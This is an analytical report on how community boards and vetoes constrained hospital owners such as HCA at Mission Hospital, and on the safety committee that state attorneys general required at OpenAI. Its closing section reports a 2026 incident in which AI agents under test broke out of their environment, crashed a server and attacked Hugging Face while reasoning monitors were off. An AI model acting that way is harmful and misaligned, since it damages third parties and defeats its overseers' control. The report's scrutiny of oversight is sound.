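If Fairhaven's hospital company were a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary, a community director on its board would face the same rule. She could argue and vote against closing the maternity ward on the grounds that it would be bad for the chain, because it might lead to a lawsuit or drive patients to a competitor. If she believed the closure would be good for the chain but bad for the town, she would have no clear legal basis for voting no. The chain probably wouldn't sue her. It could outvote her, or it could remove her unless the charter or a separate class of shares protected her seat, although removing her might breach the sale contract.

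Advisory boards like Mission's avoid this problem. Their members have contractual rights and sit outside the company, so Dogwood's appointees can refuse a request simply because it is bad for Asheville. That veto may be more useful than a vote on the company's board, if the owner ever asks for consent.

The Anadarko rule applies to wholly owned companies, and it weakens when a subsidiary cannot pay its debts. Where a charity keeps a stake, as in Rhode Island, directors generally have to treat it fairly as a part-owner. But a part-owner's ordinary legal interest is in the value of its shares, and closing an unprofitable ward may increase that value.

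Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business, except as the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore give certain decisions to someone other than the board, or limit what directors may consider when making them. A hospital's charter might require directors voting on a listed service to consider only the health of the surrounding county. OpenAI's new company has a similar clause that requires its directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions.

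The closest hospital model is Situation 1 in the 1998 ruling, where the governing documents required directors to meet the community benefit standard "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability". That venture was a limited liability company, and Delaware lets the owners of such companies expand, restrict or remove directors' duties by contract, except for a basic duty of good faith. Ordinary corporations have less freedom, and it is less certain how far their charters can replace directors' duty of loyalty. Public benefit corporations fall in between, because the statute requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

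A charter clause like this would remove the legal objection to the community director's vote, but it would not give her more votes. The other directors would have to apply the same test, and they might honestly conclude that the county could manage without a maternity ward. The charter duty would also be hard to enforce, because patients generally cannot sue directors for breaking it. Even in a public benefit corporation, only stockholders with a large enough holding can bring such a case, and in a wholly owned subsidiary the only stockholder is the chain.

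The chain could also repeal the clause, because it elects the directors who propose charter amendments and owns the shares that approve them. In both examples in the 1998 ruling, both owners must approve any amendment, which prevents this. A regulator who wants a charter clause to last would need a similar rule, such as requiring a successor foundation or the attorney general to agree to any change.

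### Control and patient care

These courts examined control, not whether patients were better off. The Fifth Circuit had "no doubt" that St. David's and its partner provided important medical care in Austin, and the city had filed a brief confirming the charity's work there. The judges treated this as beside the main point, since a charity can do a great deal of good through a venture it does not control. The jury then answered a narrow question about control for one tax year, so its verdict is not evidence that HCA's patients in Austin did better than its patients in Asheville.

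The tax rules still have some practical effect. The partnership in Austin seems to have started writing its charity-care reports only after the IRS opened its audit, which suggests that the audit led to reporting that the charity's half of the board had not secured. But the penalty for giving up control falls on the charity, while the for-profit partner keeps its share of the hospital. When a charity sells outright, as Mission did, the IRS has no venture left to examine.

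## Why did local boards and reserved seats lose authority, or keep it?

Owners rarely had to take a power away from a local body. More often they did something the body's powers did not cover, acted before its members found out, or ignored the members with little consequence. The answers to eight questions about a body's terms explain much of this.

1. Who appoints and removes the members?
2. Does the trigger cover slow decline as well as closure?
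3. Who controls the information?
4. Does the body have its own staff, lawyers and money?
5. Can it make the owner act, or only refuse?
6. Who can sue when the owner ignores it?
7. When do its powers expire?
8. Do its powers survive a resale?

The list was drawn from the same cases it explains, and nobody has tested it on other hospitals, so its items are hypotheses. One bad answer can leave a body powerless even if the other seven are good.

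### Members, trigger and information

An owner that appoints a board's members can pick people who will agree with it, and an owner that can dismiss them can replace anyone who stops agreeing. Owners seldom have to dismiss anyone, because the members know they could. Outside appointment solves this only if decisions require the outsiders' votes. Dogwood's half of each Mission board can refuse a request by itself, whereas Steward's own directors could overrule the local board in Quincy. The outside body also has to last, and in Rhode Island the nonprofit that appointed half the directors was in liquidation less than six years after the sale.

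Before the owner acts, its lawyers check whether a trigger applies by comparing the plan with the acts listed in the contract. If the plan does not match, the owner sends no request and the board has no reason to meet. Closing a ward is one decision that somebody has to make and announce, but a ward can also decline slowly through dozens of small decisions, such as leaving a post vacant or sending a nurse to another floor, and none of them looks like the listed act.

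Mission's contract shows the harm loose wording can do. It defines neither "shall not discontinue" nor "provision", according to the N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). Stein's office renegotiated much of the sale but did not change this clause or the list of services at Mission Hospital. HCA has argued that the contract is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", Jones reported for Asheville Watchdog.

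Vague wording also gives the owner time. A judge can apply clear wording without a trial, but the meaning of ambiguous wording is a question of fact, which has to go to trial if the evidence about what the parties intended conflicts. The Business Court found "shall not discontinue" ambiguous in April 2025, fifteen months before the ruling that cleared the way for a trial.

Another Asheville Watchdog reporter, Lewis, called the lack of quality-of-care requirements "a crucial omission". A measurable trigger, such as a limit on patients per nurse, would catch a decline earlier. But Mission had more patient-care staff than similar hospitals before the sale, so a contract that froze the 2018 level for ten years would have made the hospital worth less to any buyer. An owner can also meet a target for nurses while cutting other staff. Hall found that HCA's cuts included staff who draw blood, clean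 rooms and sterilise instruments.

A board cannot object to a cut it has not heard about, and the owner's managers hold the staffing figures. HCA must send Mission's boards an annual report that states whether it has ended a service or sold a hospital and covers matters such as charity care and the training of doctors. Affiliated Monitors' full list of the required contents does not include staffing levels. The report is due 120 days after HCA's financial year ends, so a board might not read about a decision made in January until the end of April the following year.

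The monitor had little success getting more information from HCA. In 2025 HCA cited state laws on trade secrets and hospital licensing to avoid answering the monitor's questions about staffing, charity care and protected services, according to Carolina Public Press. It sent other answers three weeks late, after the monitor had finished visiting the hospitals. HCA also offered to read the monitor's report before publication and mark what it wanted removed. The monitor refused but still left out everything HCA had called proprietary. HCA says it is keeping its promises, but residents cannot check the staffing figures themselves.

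### Money, powers and the right to sue

An owner that wants to end a service will bring figures to support its case. A board needs an accountant to look for other explanations of a loss and a lawyer to read the contract's exceptions. Without them, the members have to take the owner's word or refuse with no way to check its case. At Frisbie, HCA had to contribute at most $15,000 towards professional advice on a proposal, while Dogwood could afford to hire a monitoring firm every year.

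Paying for a monitor does not guarantee scrutiny. WUNC (2024) reported that Gibbins Advisors, Mission's first monitor, found no noncompliance in any of its four annual reviews, despite a series of complaints and lawsuits. Dogwood then expanded the job to include public meetings and a way for residents to submit complaints. Gibbins did not apply for the larger role, and the next monitor found three potential breaches in its first review.

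The larger role may explain the difference, and so may the new team's experience. Its leader told Carolina Public Press that pointed questions from a retired hospital executive had caught HCA off guard. But state inspectors also found patients in immediate jeopardy in 2023, so the second monitor had evidence that Gibbins lacked.

The fifth question matters most when the owner leaves posts vacant, as the chain did with Fairhaven's obstetricians. None of the local boards could order an owner to hire, reopen or repair anything. The Pennsylvania foundation came closest when its lawsuit led to an agreement that Prospect would look for a buyer. Regulators have a sensible reason to withhold this power, because a board that can order spending without having to find the money could ruin a hospital.

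An owner that ignores a board faces only what a court later orders it to pay or do, and somebody must have the right to bring the case. The members of Mission's boards don't have that right. Buncombe County, where the hospital stands, tried to join the state's lawsuit, arguing that Attorney General Stein was about to leave office and that the case might not continue without him. The court refused, partly because the county was not a party to the sale contract, according to WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024). It also thought the attorney general adequately represented the county's interests. Stein's successor has kept the case going, which so far supports the court's view on that point.

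A party that can sue may still have a weak remedy. According to Mountain Xpress, Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, said Mission's contract provides no monetary penalties, only specific performance, meaning that HCA has to do what it promised. If she is right, an owner that loses in court must start honoring its promise but can keep the money it saved by breaking it.

Enforcement can be slow. In July 2026 the monitor reported that industrial rehabilitation and some paediatric specialties had declined at Mission, and recommended talks with HCA and, if those failed, action to secure specific performance, according to Clifford. The case about emergency and cancer care was by then more than two and a half years old and had no trial date, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. HCA also disputes whether the attorney general gave Dogwood proper notice before suing, and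 the Business Court has not decided that question. Prospect had more to lose from delay in Rhode Island, because $80 million of its money was already in escrow there.

### Expiry and resale

An owner that knows when a veto expires can wait until then, and waiting gets easier every year. Steward's promises about Carney Hospital expired almost nine years before the hospital closed.

After January 2029, Mission Hospital's services keep only a weaker protection, and even that can end if the hospital lacks qualified doctors or other clinical staff. An owner that had let a department's staff dwindle for ten years might therefore find it easier to end the service in the eleventh year.

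Protections without an end date can end too. In 1995 North Carolina let Mission merge with its Asheville competitor, St. Joseph's, on condition that the state supervise its finances. The legislature ended that supervision effective 2016. Hall found that officials had apparently not foreseen that this might lead to a sale to a large out-of-state company.

Reserved seats can also be lost in a resale, because a sale contract binds only the companies that signed it. The next owner may take over the promises, as Tenet did in Detroit when it bought Vanguard, but Legacy DMC's nominee still lost the seat on Vanguard's board.

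Stein's office planned for a possible resale at Mission. HCA needs consent to sell a hospital before 2029, and Dogwood may bid in any sale. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, Dogwood may buy the hospital at fair market value if nobody else makes an offer, and it may pass this right to the foundation attached to that hospital. Dogwood has close to $2 billion, so it could use the right, whereas CharterCARE Community Board could hardly have afforded to use one.

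### A ward that never closes

Suppose that Fairhaven, the invented hospital, has a 24-bed medical ward with 30 full-time nurses. An outside charity appoints the whole local board, which has a firm veto, but only over closing a ward. To save money, the chain cuts the ward's nurses by a third over two years.

If each nurse works 1,800 hours a year, 30 nurses supply 54,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so about six nurses are on duty at any time, with four patients each. Twenty nurses supply 36,000 hours, which puts about four on duty, with six patients each. Cutting the number of nurses by a third raises each nurse's load by half. The chain could keep the load at four patients by leaving eight beds empty, but people would wait in the emergency department for a bed. If a nurse costs $100,000 a year, the chain saves $1 million a year either way.

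The chain does not have to dismiss anyone. Five nurses leave each year for ordinary reasons, and it leaves their posts vacant.

| When | What happens | What the board can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Headquarters lowers the ward's staffing budget | Nothing, because the board does not approve budgets |
| Months 2 to 12 | Five nurses leave and the chain replaces none of them | Nothing, because nobody has proposed anything |
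| Month 14 | The ward takes four beds out of use "until staffing improves" | Nothing, because the ward is still open |
| Month 16 | The chain's annual report states that no ward has closed | Whether to accept the report |
| Months 13 to 24 | Five more nurses leave | Nothing |
| Month 25 onwards | The ward stays open with 20 nurses | Nothing |

The board's independence made no difference, because it voted only on a report, and the report was accurate. The members could have learned about the nurses from a neighbour who worked on the ward. If they had asked for the figures, the chain could have called them confidential, and the board has no money for a lawyer to dispute that. It also cannot sue the chain or order it to recruit.

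The charity that appoints the board might be able to sue, but it would have to persuade a judge that a ward that is still open counts as closed. That would be harder than the case in North Carolina, where the state can at least argue about the meaning of "discontinue". The promise would also get closer to expiring while the case went on. If the chain then sold Fairhaven under a contract that protected services "at their current level", that level would be 20 nurses.

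Suppose instead that the contract required the board's consent before the ward fell below 26 nurses. The chain would reach that point late in the first year, and the board would refuse, but the posts would still be empty. With this better trigger, the cut would breach the contract, but someone would still have to make the chain fill the posts. The contract might require the chain to pay the unspent wages into a fund for the ward until it did, so that it would no longer save money by waiting.

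The chain might also reply, truthfully, that it had advertised the posts and nobody had applied. The board could judge that reply only if it knew what pay the chain had offered and how many people had left because of the workload. Hall found that Mission's cuts hurt its reputation as an employer and made recruiting harder, so an owner can be partly responsible for a real shortage.

### Did the owners' finances decide the outcome?

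A sceptic could argue that these terms matter little, because an owner keeps profitable services, cuts unprofitable ones, and closes the hospital when the cash runs out, whatever powers the local board has. This explanation fits Steward and Prospect well, whose hospitals closed under several kinds of local body.

It also fits what charities do with their own hospitals. Before the sale to HCA, Mission's nonprofit board voted to close the labour and delivery department at its Blue Ridge hospital, in a county where only 173 babies had been born the year before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mission Health's Blue Ridge Hospital to end labor and delivery services*. Mission had announced a similar plan for Angel Medical Center a month earlier. People protested outside Blue Ridge. The directors who voted for the closure had more control over the hospital than any advisory board has had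 since.

HCA reduced staff at Mission while profits rose to several times their old level, which does not fit well with the claim that owners cut when they run out of money. It fits better if owners cut because they have an incentive to. Hall's sources thought HCA could trade quality for lower costs at Mission because patients had almost nowhere else to go. Most other HCA hospitals face more local competition, which could restrain an owner even without a board.

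Regional Medical Center in San José, California, which HCA used to own, offers a rough comparison. It closed its maternity services in 2020, according to Santa Clara County's *'Deeply Concerning'*. In 2024 HCA announced that it would close the trauma centre too. The county executive called HCA highly profitable but said local officials had no authority to block the decision, San José Spotlight reported. The state had that authority and declined to use it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *State won't interfere with HCA California hospital service cuts, closures*.

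In Asheville, HCA needed the Advisory Board's written consent to end trauma care, and as far as the record shows it never asked. The veto may have changed the form of the cuts, since HCA closed a department in San José, where it could do so openly, but kept trauma care open in Asheville with fewer staff. The hospitals also differ in how many patients a closure would affect. HCA's spokeswoman said the San José closure would affect less than 2 percent of patients, whereas Mission has the only trauma centre in its region, so HCA may have wanted to keep it anyway.

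### Were the boards meant to have authority at all?

Alternatively, the boards may have worked as intended, because their purpose was to advise the owner and reassure the town. In HuffPost, Sisk presented the promises about services in the first version of the Mission contract, and the boards that could waive them, as a way to ease concerns about losing services. The 2023 meetings, some as short as 15 minutes, look more like a formality than an attempt to supervise a hospital company.

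An episode in Brevard, a small town with a Mission hospital, supports this reading. Two members of the hospital's board resigned over HCA's ownership, and the mayor wrote to HCA's chief executive about departing doctors and low staffing. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the chief executive came to meet local leaders and that they discussed, among other subjects, forming a community advisory group. The hospital already had a Local Advisory Board with the power to veto closures, but local leaders do not seem to have thought of it as the place to take a complaint. The mayor's letter led to a meeting with the chief executive, and no vote of the advisory board is known to have done the same.

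The contract's text is evidence that reassurance wasn't the only aim. Stein's office bargained for the monitor's consent and for much narrower exceptions, and lawyers don't usually work that hard on a ceremonial body. It may be that the seller wanted to calm the town and the attorney general wanted a real veto. Reassurance is a better explanation for Quincy, where the local board never had the last word. If Mission's boards were meant to give advice, one short meeting a year left little time for it.

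The explanations overlap. Money probably determines whether an owner wants to make cuts and whether a hospital survives. The contract terms better explain why the cuts at Mission took a form that gave no board a vote. Sellers and towns may have accepted weak terms because they wanted reassurance.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from cases where the owner stays the same and the board's terms change, or where an owner openly asks for something the town opposes.

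| What to look for | If the terms matter | If finances decide | If the boards are for reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the same owner and similar profits, with and without a veto | Fewer closures where there is a veto, and perhaps more thinning of staff | The same cuts in both | The same cuts in both |
| A request to end a service that the town wants | The outside members refuse and the service continues | The outside members refuse and the service ends anyway | The outside members approve |
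| The end of a veto | Closures rise soon afterwards | Closures follow losses, whatever the date | No change |

A request for the boards' consent would be the most useful evidence because each explanation predicts a different result. Mission's boards had received none by mid-2024, but the lawsuit could change that. If the court adopts the state's reading of "shall not discontinue", HCA will need written consent for deep cuts as well as closures. Because the owner, the market and the appointing bodies would stay the same, this would be close to an experiment on the effect of widening the consent requirement.

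Another test will come in January 2029, when HCA's ten-year promise about services at the five small hospitals ends. If several wards close in the following year or two, that would suggest the veto had been holding HCA back. If they stay open, HCA probably never wanted to close them, and the boards deserve less credit.

HCA's internal files might provide part of the answer sooner. A memo showing that HCA dropped a planned closure because it expected Dogwood's appointees to refuse would be the first direct evidence that one of these vetoes had worked.

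## What committee did the attorneys general require at OpenAI?

Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring if it met certain conditions, much as other attorneys general had done with hospital sales. They required OpenAI to keep its existing Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, preserve the committee's power to stop the release of an AI model, and bind the new for-profit company to the committee by contract. These powers go further than those of Mission's advisory boards, which could only refuse requests. But in late 2025 three of the committee's four members also sat on the for-profit company's board, and OpenAI has not published the documents that define what the committee can do.

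### How the nonprofit kept the committee

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, did not include such a committee. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Jennings had opened her review that October, and she later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states.

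The memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated 27 October 2025, is a signed agreement between California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day. The two documents are very similar. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two advocacy organisations, pairs their corresponding paragraphs on control and safety. California also obtained promises about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

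Anthropic, a rival AI company, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses some of its directors, but Anthropic set up the trust voluntarily, not because a regulator required it.

### The shares that control the company

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the PBC when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit controls the PBC through a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. A 26 percent stake would not normally give it that control.

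The Class N shares also carry consent rights. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or weaken the Class N shares. These rights last as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Most of HCA's promises at Mission, by contrast, run for ten years.

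Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's charter that shareholders as well as the nonprofit can remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match the stakes at closing and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it by abstaining. The nonprofit would fill any seat left empty by a removal. For now this is a small threat to the nonprofit's control, but its stake will shrink if the company keeps selling new stock.

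A more serious weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit had eight directors at the time of the restructuring, and all except the committee's chair also became directors of the PBC. OpenAI said this was "to avoid fragmented governance". To replace the PBC's board, the nonprofit's board would have to remove almost all of its own members from their PBC seats.

In hospital conversions, attorneys general usually insist on separate boards. Rhode Island's ban on shared directors left the local nonprofit short of information. OpenAI's nonprofit directors should not have that problem, because most of them see everything the PBC's board sees, but they are poorly placed to disagree with that board.

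### What the committee can do

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the for-profit business directly, so a committee of the nonprofit's board could make decisions for the whole enterprise. The PBC has its own board, which would ordinarily make the final decision on what the company releases. Because the nonprofit is a separate corporation, a committee of its board can overrule the PBC's board only if it has been given the right to do so.

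Under the memorandum, that right comes from two documents. The first is a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs without a meeting, which the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. It makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in both developing and deploying models. The second is a new contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, which must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on those subjects, consistent with how the committee worked before.

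The memorandum also confirms that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Those thresholds are presumably those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release.

Suppose a new model falls just short of the company's threshold for dangerous help with cyberattacks, and the company's rules allow its release. The committee's members think the tests were too short, so they ask for another month of testing and for the riskiest features to be limited to customers the company has vetted. The company cannot refuse on the ground that the model passed. At Frisbie, the exception for loss-making services seems to have let HCA bypass the Advisory Board. The attorneys general ruled out the corresponding exception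 at OpenAI.

The committee's power to order safeguards goes beyond a veto, because it can require the company to do something the company did not propose. The committee can initiate action only on a narrow subject, as the university could with the curriculum in the teacher-training venture that the IRS approved. It does not set the PBC's budget or choose its executives, and it is unclear whether "mitigation measures" could include an order to hire more safety staff.

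The wording is less clear about when the committee can step in than about what it can then do. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the sentence about halting mentions only releases. A model can do harm before its release, such as during testing or internal use. Whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test probably depends on how the contract defines the approval right.

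The meaning of "safety and security" is also open to interpretation. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, read it broadly in an Associated Press interview, saying the committee's concerns ranged from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The memorandum has a separate paragraph on protecting teenagers, which does not mention the committee.

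### The duty to consider only the mission

The PBC's charter, based on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This requirement covers the committee's decisions and the board's decisions on the same subjects. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

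This clause matters because three of the committee's members sit on both boards. Under it, a PBC director who votes to delay a profitable model is doing what the charter requires, whereas the community director at Fairhaven had no clear legal basis for voting against her company's interest. The clause is also harder to repeal than a promise in an ordinary subsidiary's charter. Not For Private Gain traces it to the article that states the PBC's mission, which the PBC cannot amend without the nonprofit's approval.

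The clause covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly extend to other subjects where money and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The group also worried about a warrant that will give the nonprofit more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, because it could make the nonprofit favour speed over caution. A director who may not consider stockholders' profits could still sincerely believe that a higher share price serves the mission, because it would pay for more medical research by the nonprofit.

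### Who sits on the committee and what they learn

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The memorandum names him as the first chair and requires that the chair always be a director of the nonprofit and never of the PBC. It does not set the size of the committee, limit how many other members may sit on the PBC's board, or specify how the committee votes. The other members in late 2025 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led U.S. Cyber Command. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter would need the votes of at least two members who were also PBC directors to stop a release.

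Kolter has much better access to information than Mission's boards had. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, without a vote. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about the safety and security of AI. This right covers only what reaches the directors, so it would not give him a worrying test result that engineers had not reported to the board.

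A separate term could fill part of that gap by requiring the PBC to sign a support agreement that gives the nonprofit free, reasonable access to its employees, research and models. The nonprofit's board settles disputes about what is reasonable, and the PBC cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's consent. Few hospital foundations had anything like it. However, the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, so a committee that wanted ten engineers might need the support of a board made up mostly of PBC directors. The memorandum sets no minimum staff or budget for the committee. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own, and urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

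The attorneys general tried to address the overlap between the boards in two ways. People who serve on both must take yearly training on their separate duties, though the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The attorneys general also required that, within a year, at least one director in addition to the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board.

California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit board, and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to that role. This wording suggested that a director would give up a PBC seat. Instead, in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a newcomer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and the directors who held both seats kept them. Delaware's version requires only two nonprofit-only directors, and his appointment met that requirement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, called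 this "the bare minimum".

### What the states can see and enforce

Neither attorney general has a say over individual models. Their offices mostly learn about changes to the structure, as the California terms show.

| Act | Who decides | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The PBC, unless the committee objects | No notice |
| Appointing a PBC director | The nonprofit's board | No notice |
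| Changing the PBC's mission | The PBC, with the nonprofit's approval | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Transferring control of the PBC | The PBC, with the nonprofit's approval | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Materially changing the committee's authority | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Materially changing the committee's contract | The PBC and the nonprofit | A copy, promptly |

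For the acts that need 21 days' notice, the state can hire experts to review the plan and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs, but the notice doesn't give it a veto. By contrast, Rhode Island's attorney general reserved the right to refuse when the new hospital owner wanted to mortgage its buildings. If Bonta objected to a change at OpenAI and the nonprofit went ahead, he would have to persuade a judge.

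The memorandum also requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. It does not require the Safety and Security Committee to meet with the state, which seems an odd omission given how much depends on that committee. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

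Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum lists no penalties and lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of the promises concern what the PBC will do. An outside group that thinks the committee is failing can complain to Bonta but has no rights under the agreement.

In one respect, the states have a stronger position than they had with hospitals. HCA is not a charity, so North Carolina could only enforce a contract against it. OpenAI's committee belongs to a charity whose directors owe duties to its mission and to the public, and attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain argues that attorneys general could therefore intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is plausible, but courts are usually reluctant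 to second-guess a board that can show it considered the question, and a judge might find the technical evidence hard to assess.

Jennings suggested she would be willing to try. She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the 2024 written consent or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, the support agreement and the company's interpretation of "safety and security" are also private. The public therefore knows that the committee has an approval right but not which actions need approval, how long the committee has to respond, or what happens if the PBC goes ahead without asking.

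California tried to define the scope of the right by referring to "current practice", but this does not help outsiders much because they did not know what the practice was. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authority, including the power to delay a release until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever used that authority, because its proceedings were confidential.

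Bonta's office should be able to check the wording, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to hand over the committee's contract and any material amendment. There may be good reasons to keep some of the contract private, since a procedure for securing models could help someone steal them, but that would not justify withholding a list of the decisions that need approval. Reporters in Asheville could read the sale contract for Mission and point out that it set no standard for quality of care, but nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can check the committee's contract in this way.

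### Real power or an illusion?

Officials in both states presented the result as a success. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Senator Chris Coons of Delaware responded more warmly. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), he welcomed a solution that kept a nonprofit in control and praised Delaware's position in corporate governance. The state earns a good deal from being the legal home of large companies, which gave him another reason to welcome the agreement.

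In *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. He compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, so the episode supports Weissman's view more than it refutes it.

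Not For Private Gain's position was between these two. It called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and considered the approval right over safety and security the most important gain. But it considered the outcome a loss compared with the structure before 2025. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and had reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence, the highly capable AI that OpenAI was founded to build. It now has the committee's powers over safety and security and the power to choose directors.

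Weissman and Not For Private Gain agree about most of the facts. Weissman judges the nonprofit by what it has done, and his doubt is reasonable on that basis. But a right to halt a release would remain legally enforceable even if the committee never used it, and the December 2024 plan would have left nobody in the nonprofit with such a right. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode who signed the Not For Private Gain statement, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic". He thought the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but might also turn out to be only words on paper.

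The statement he signed listed five things to watch over the following year: whether directors who sat on both boards kept their two roles apart, whether the new nonprofit-only director had relevant expertise, whether the nonprofit hired a chief executive independent of the PBC, whether the committee got staff, and whether OpenAI published more about how the arrangement worked.

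## What has OpenAI's committee done since the restructuring?

The committee's chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. Since then, most public information about the committee has come from short statements in which OpenAI said it was keeping the committee informed about a serious security incident. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the incident, or in the pauses and the shelved release that followed. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued both OpenAI entities over the incident, under laws that he could use against any company.

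### Two delays that Kolter described under oath

In 2025, Zico Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever held up a model. He had to answer in May 2026 as a witness in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." Kolter said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

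The informal delays may be the more useful power. If a model cannot go out until the committee has finished its review, members can delay the release by asking for another test, without first winning a vote. The testimony also suggests that OpenAI routinely brings its models to the committee, whereas HCA decided for itself whether Mission's boards had anything to vote on.

The committee was already at work in 2024, so one or both of the formal requests Kolter described may date from before the restructuring, when the nonprofit still managed the business directly. Any from that period would be weak evidence of how the new company responds to a delay. Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee made the requests, but it called the testimony encouraging and, on that evidence, rated OpenAI as complying with its promise that the committee could halt releases.

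The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A request that would have made the company give up a product launch or lose a large customer would be a much better test, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever made one.

### Who decided what before the Hugging Face attack?

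In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it included the decisions OpenAI's staff made in the weeks before the breakout.

Not For Private Gain reconstructed those decisions, largely from OpenAI's own reports. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation the agents were taking, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face came days later. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

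It is not known whether anyone told the committee about any of this. Staff may not have reported the problems to the PBC's directors, in which case Kolter's right to see whatever the directors see would not have helped him. Or the committee may have known and accepted the company's judgment. The remedy would be better reporting in the first case and perhaps different committee members in the second. An innocent explanation is plausible for May, when a team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. It is less plausible after the agents had crashed a server.

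Kolter described a review that comes before release, so it would have missed one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI (2026) called that model an "internal-only research prototype" and never intended to release it. The committee might have set rules for internal tests in advance, but there is no public sign that it did.

### Briefings and oversight after the attack

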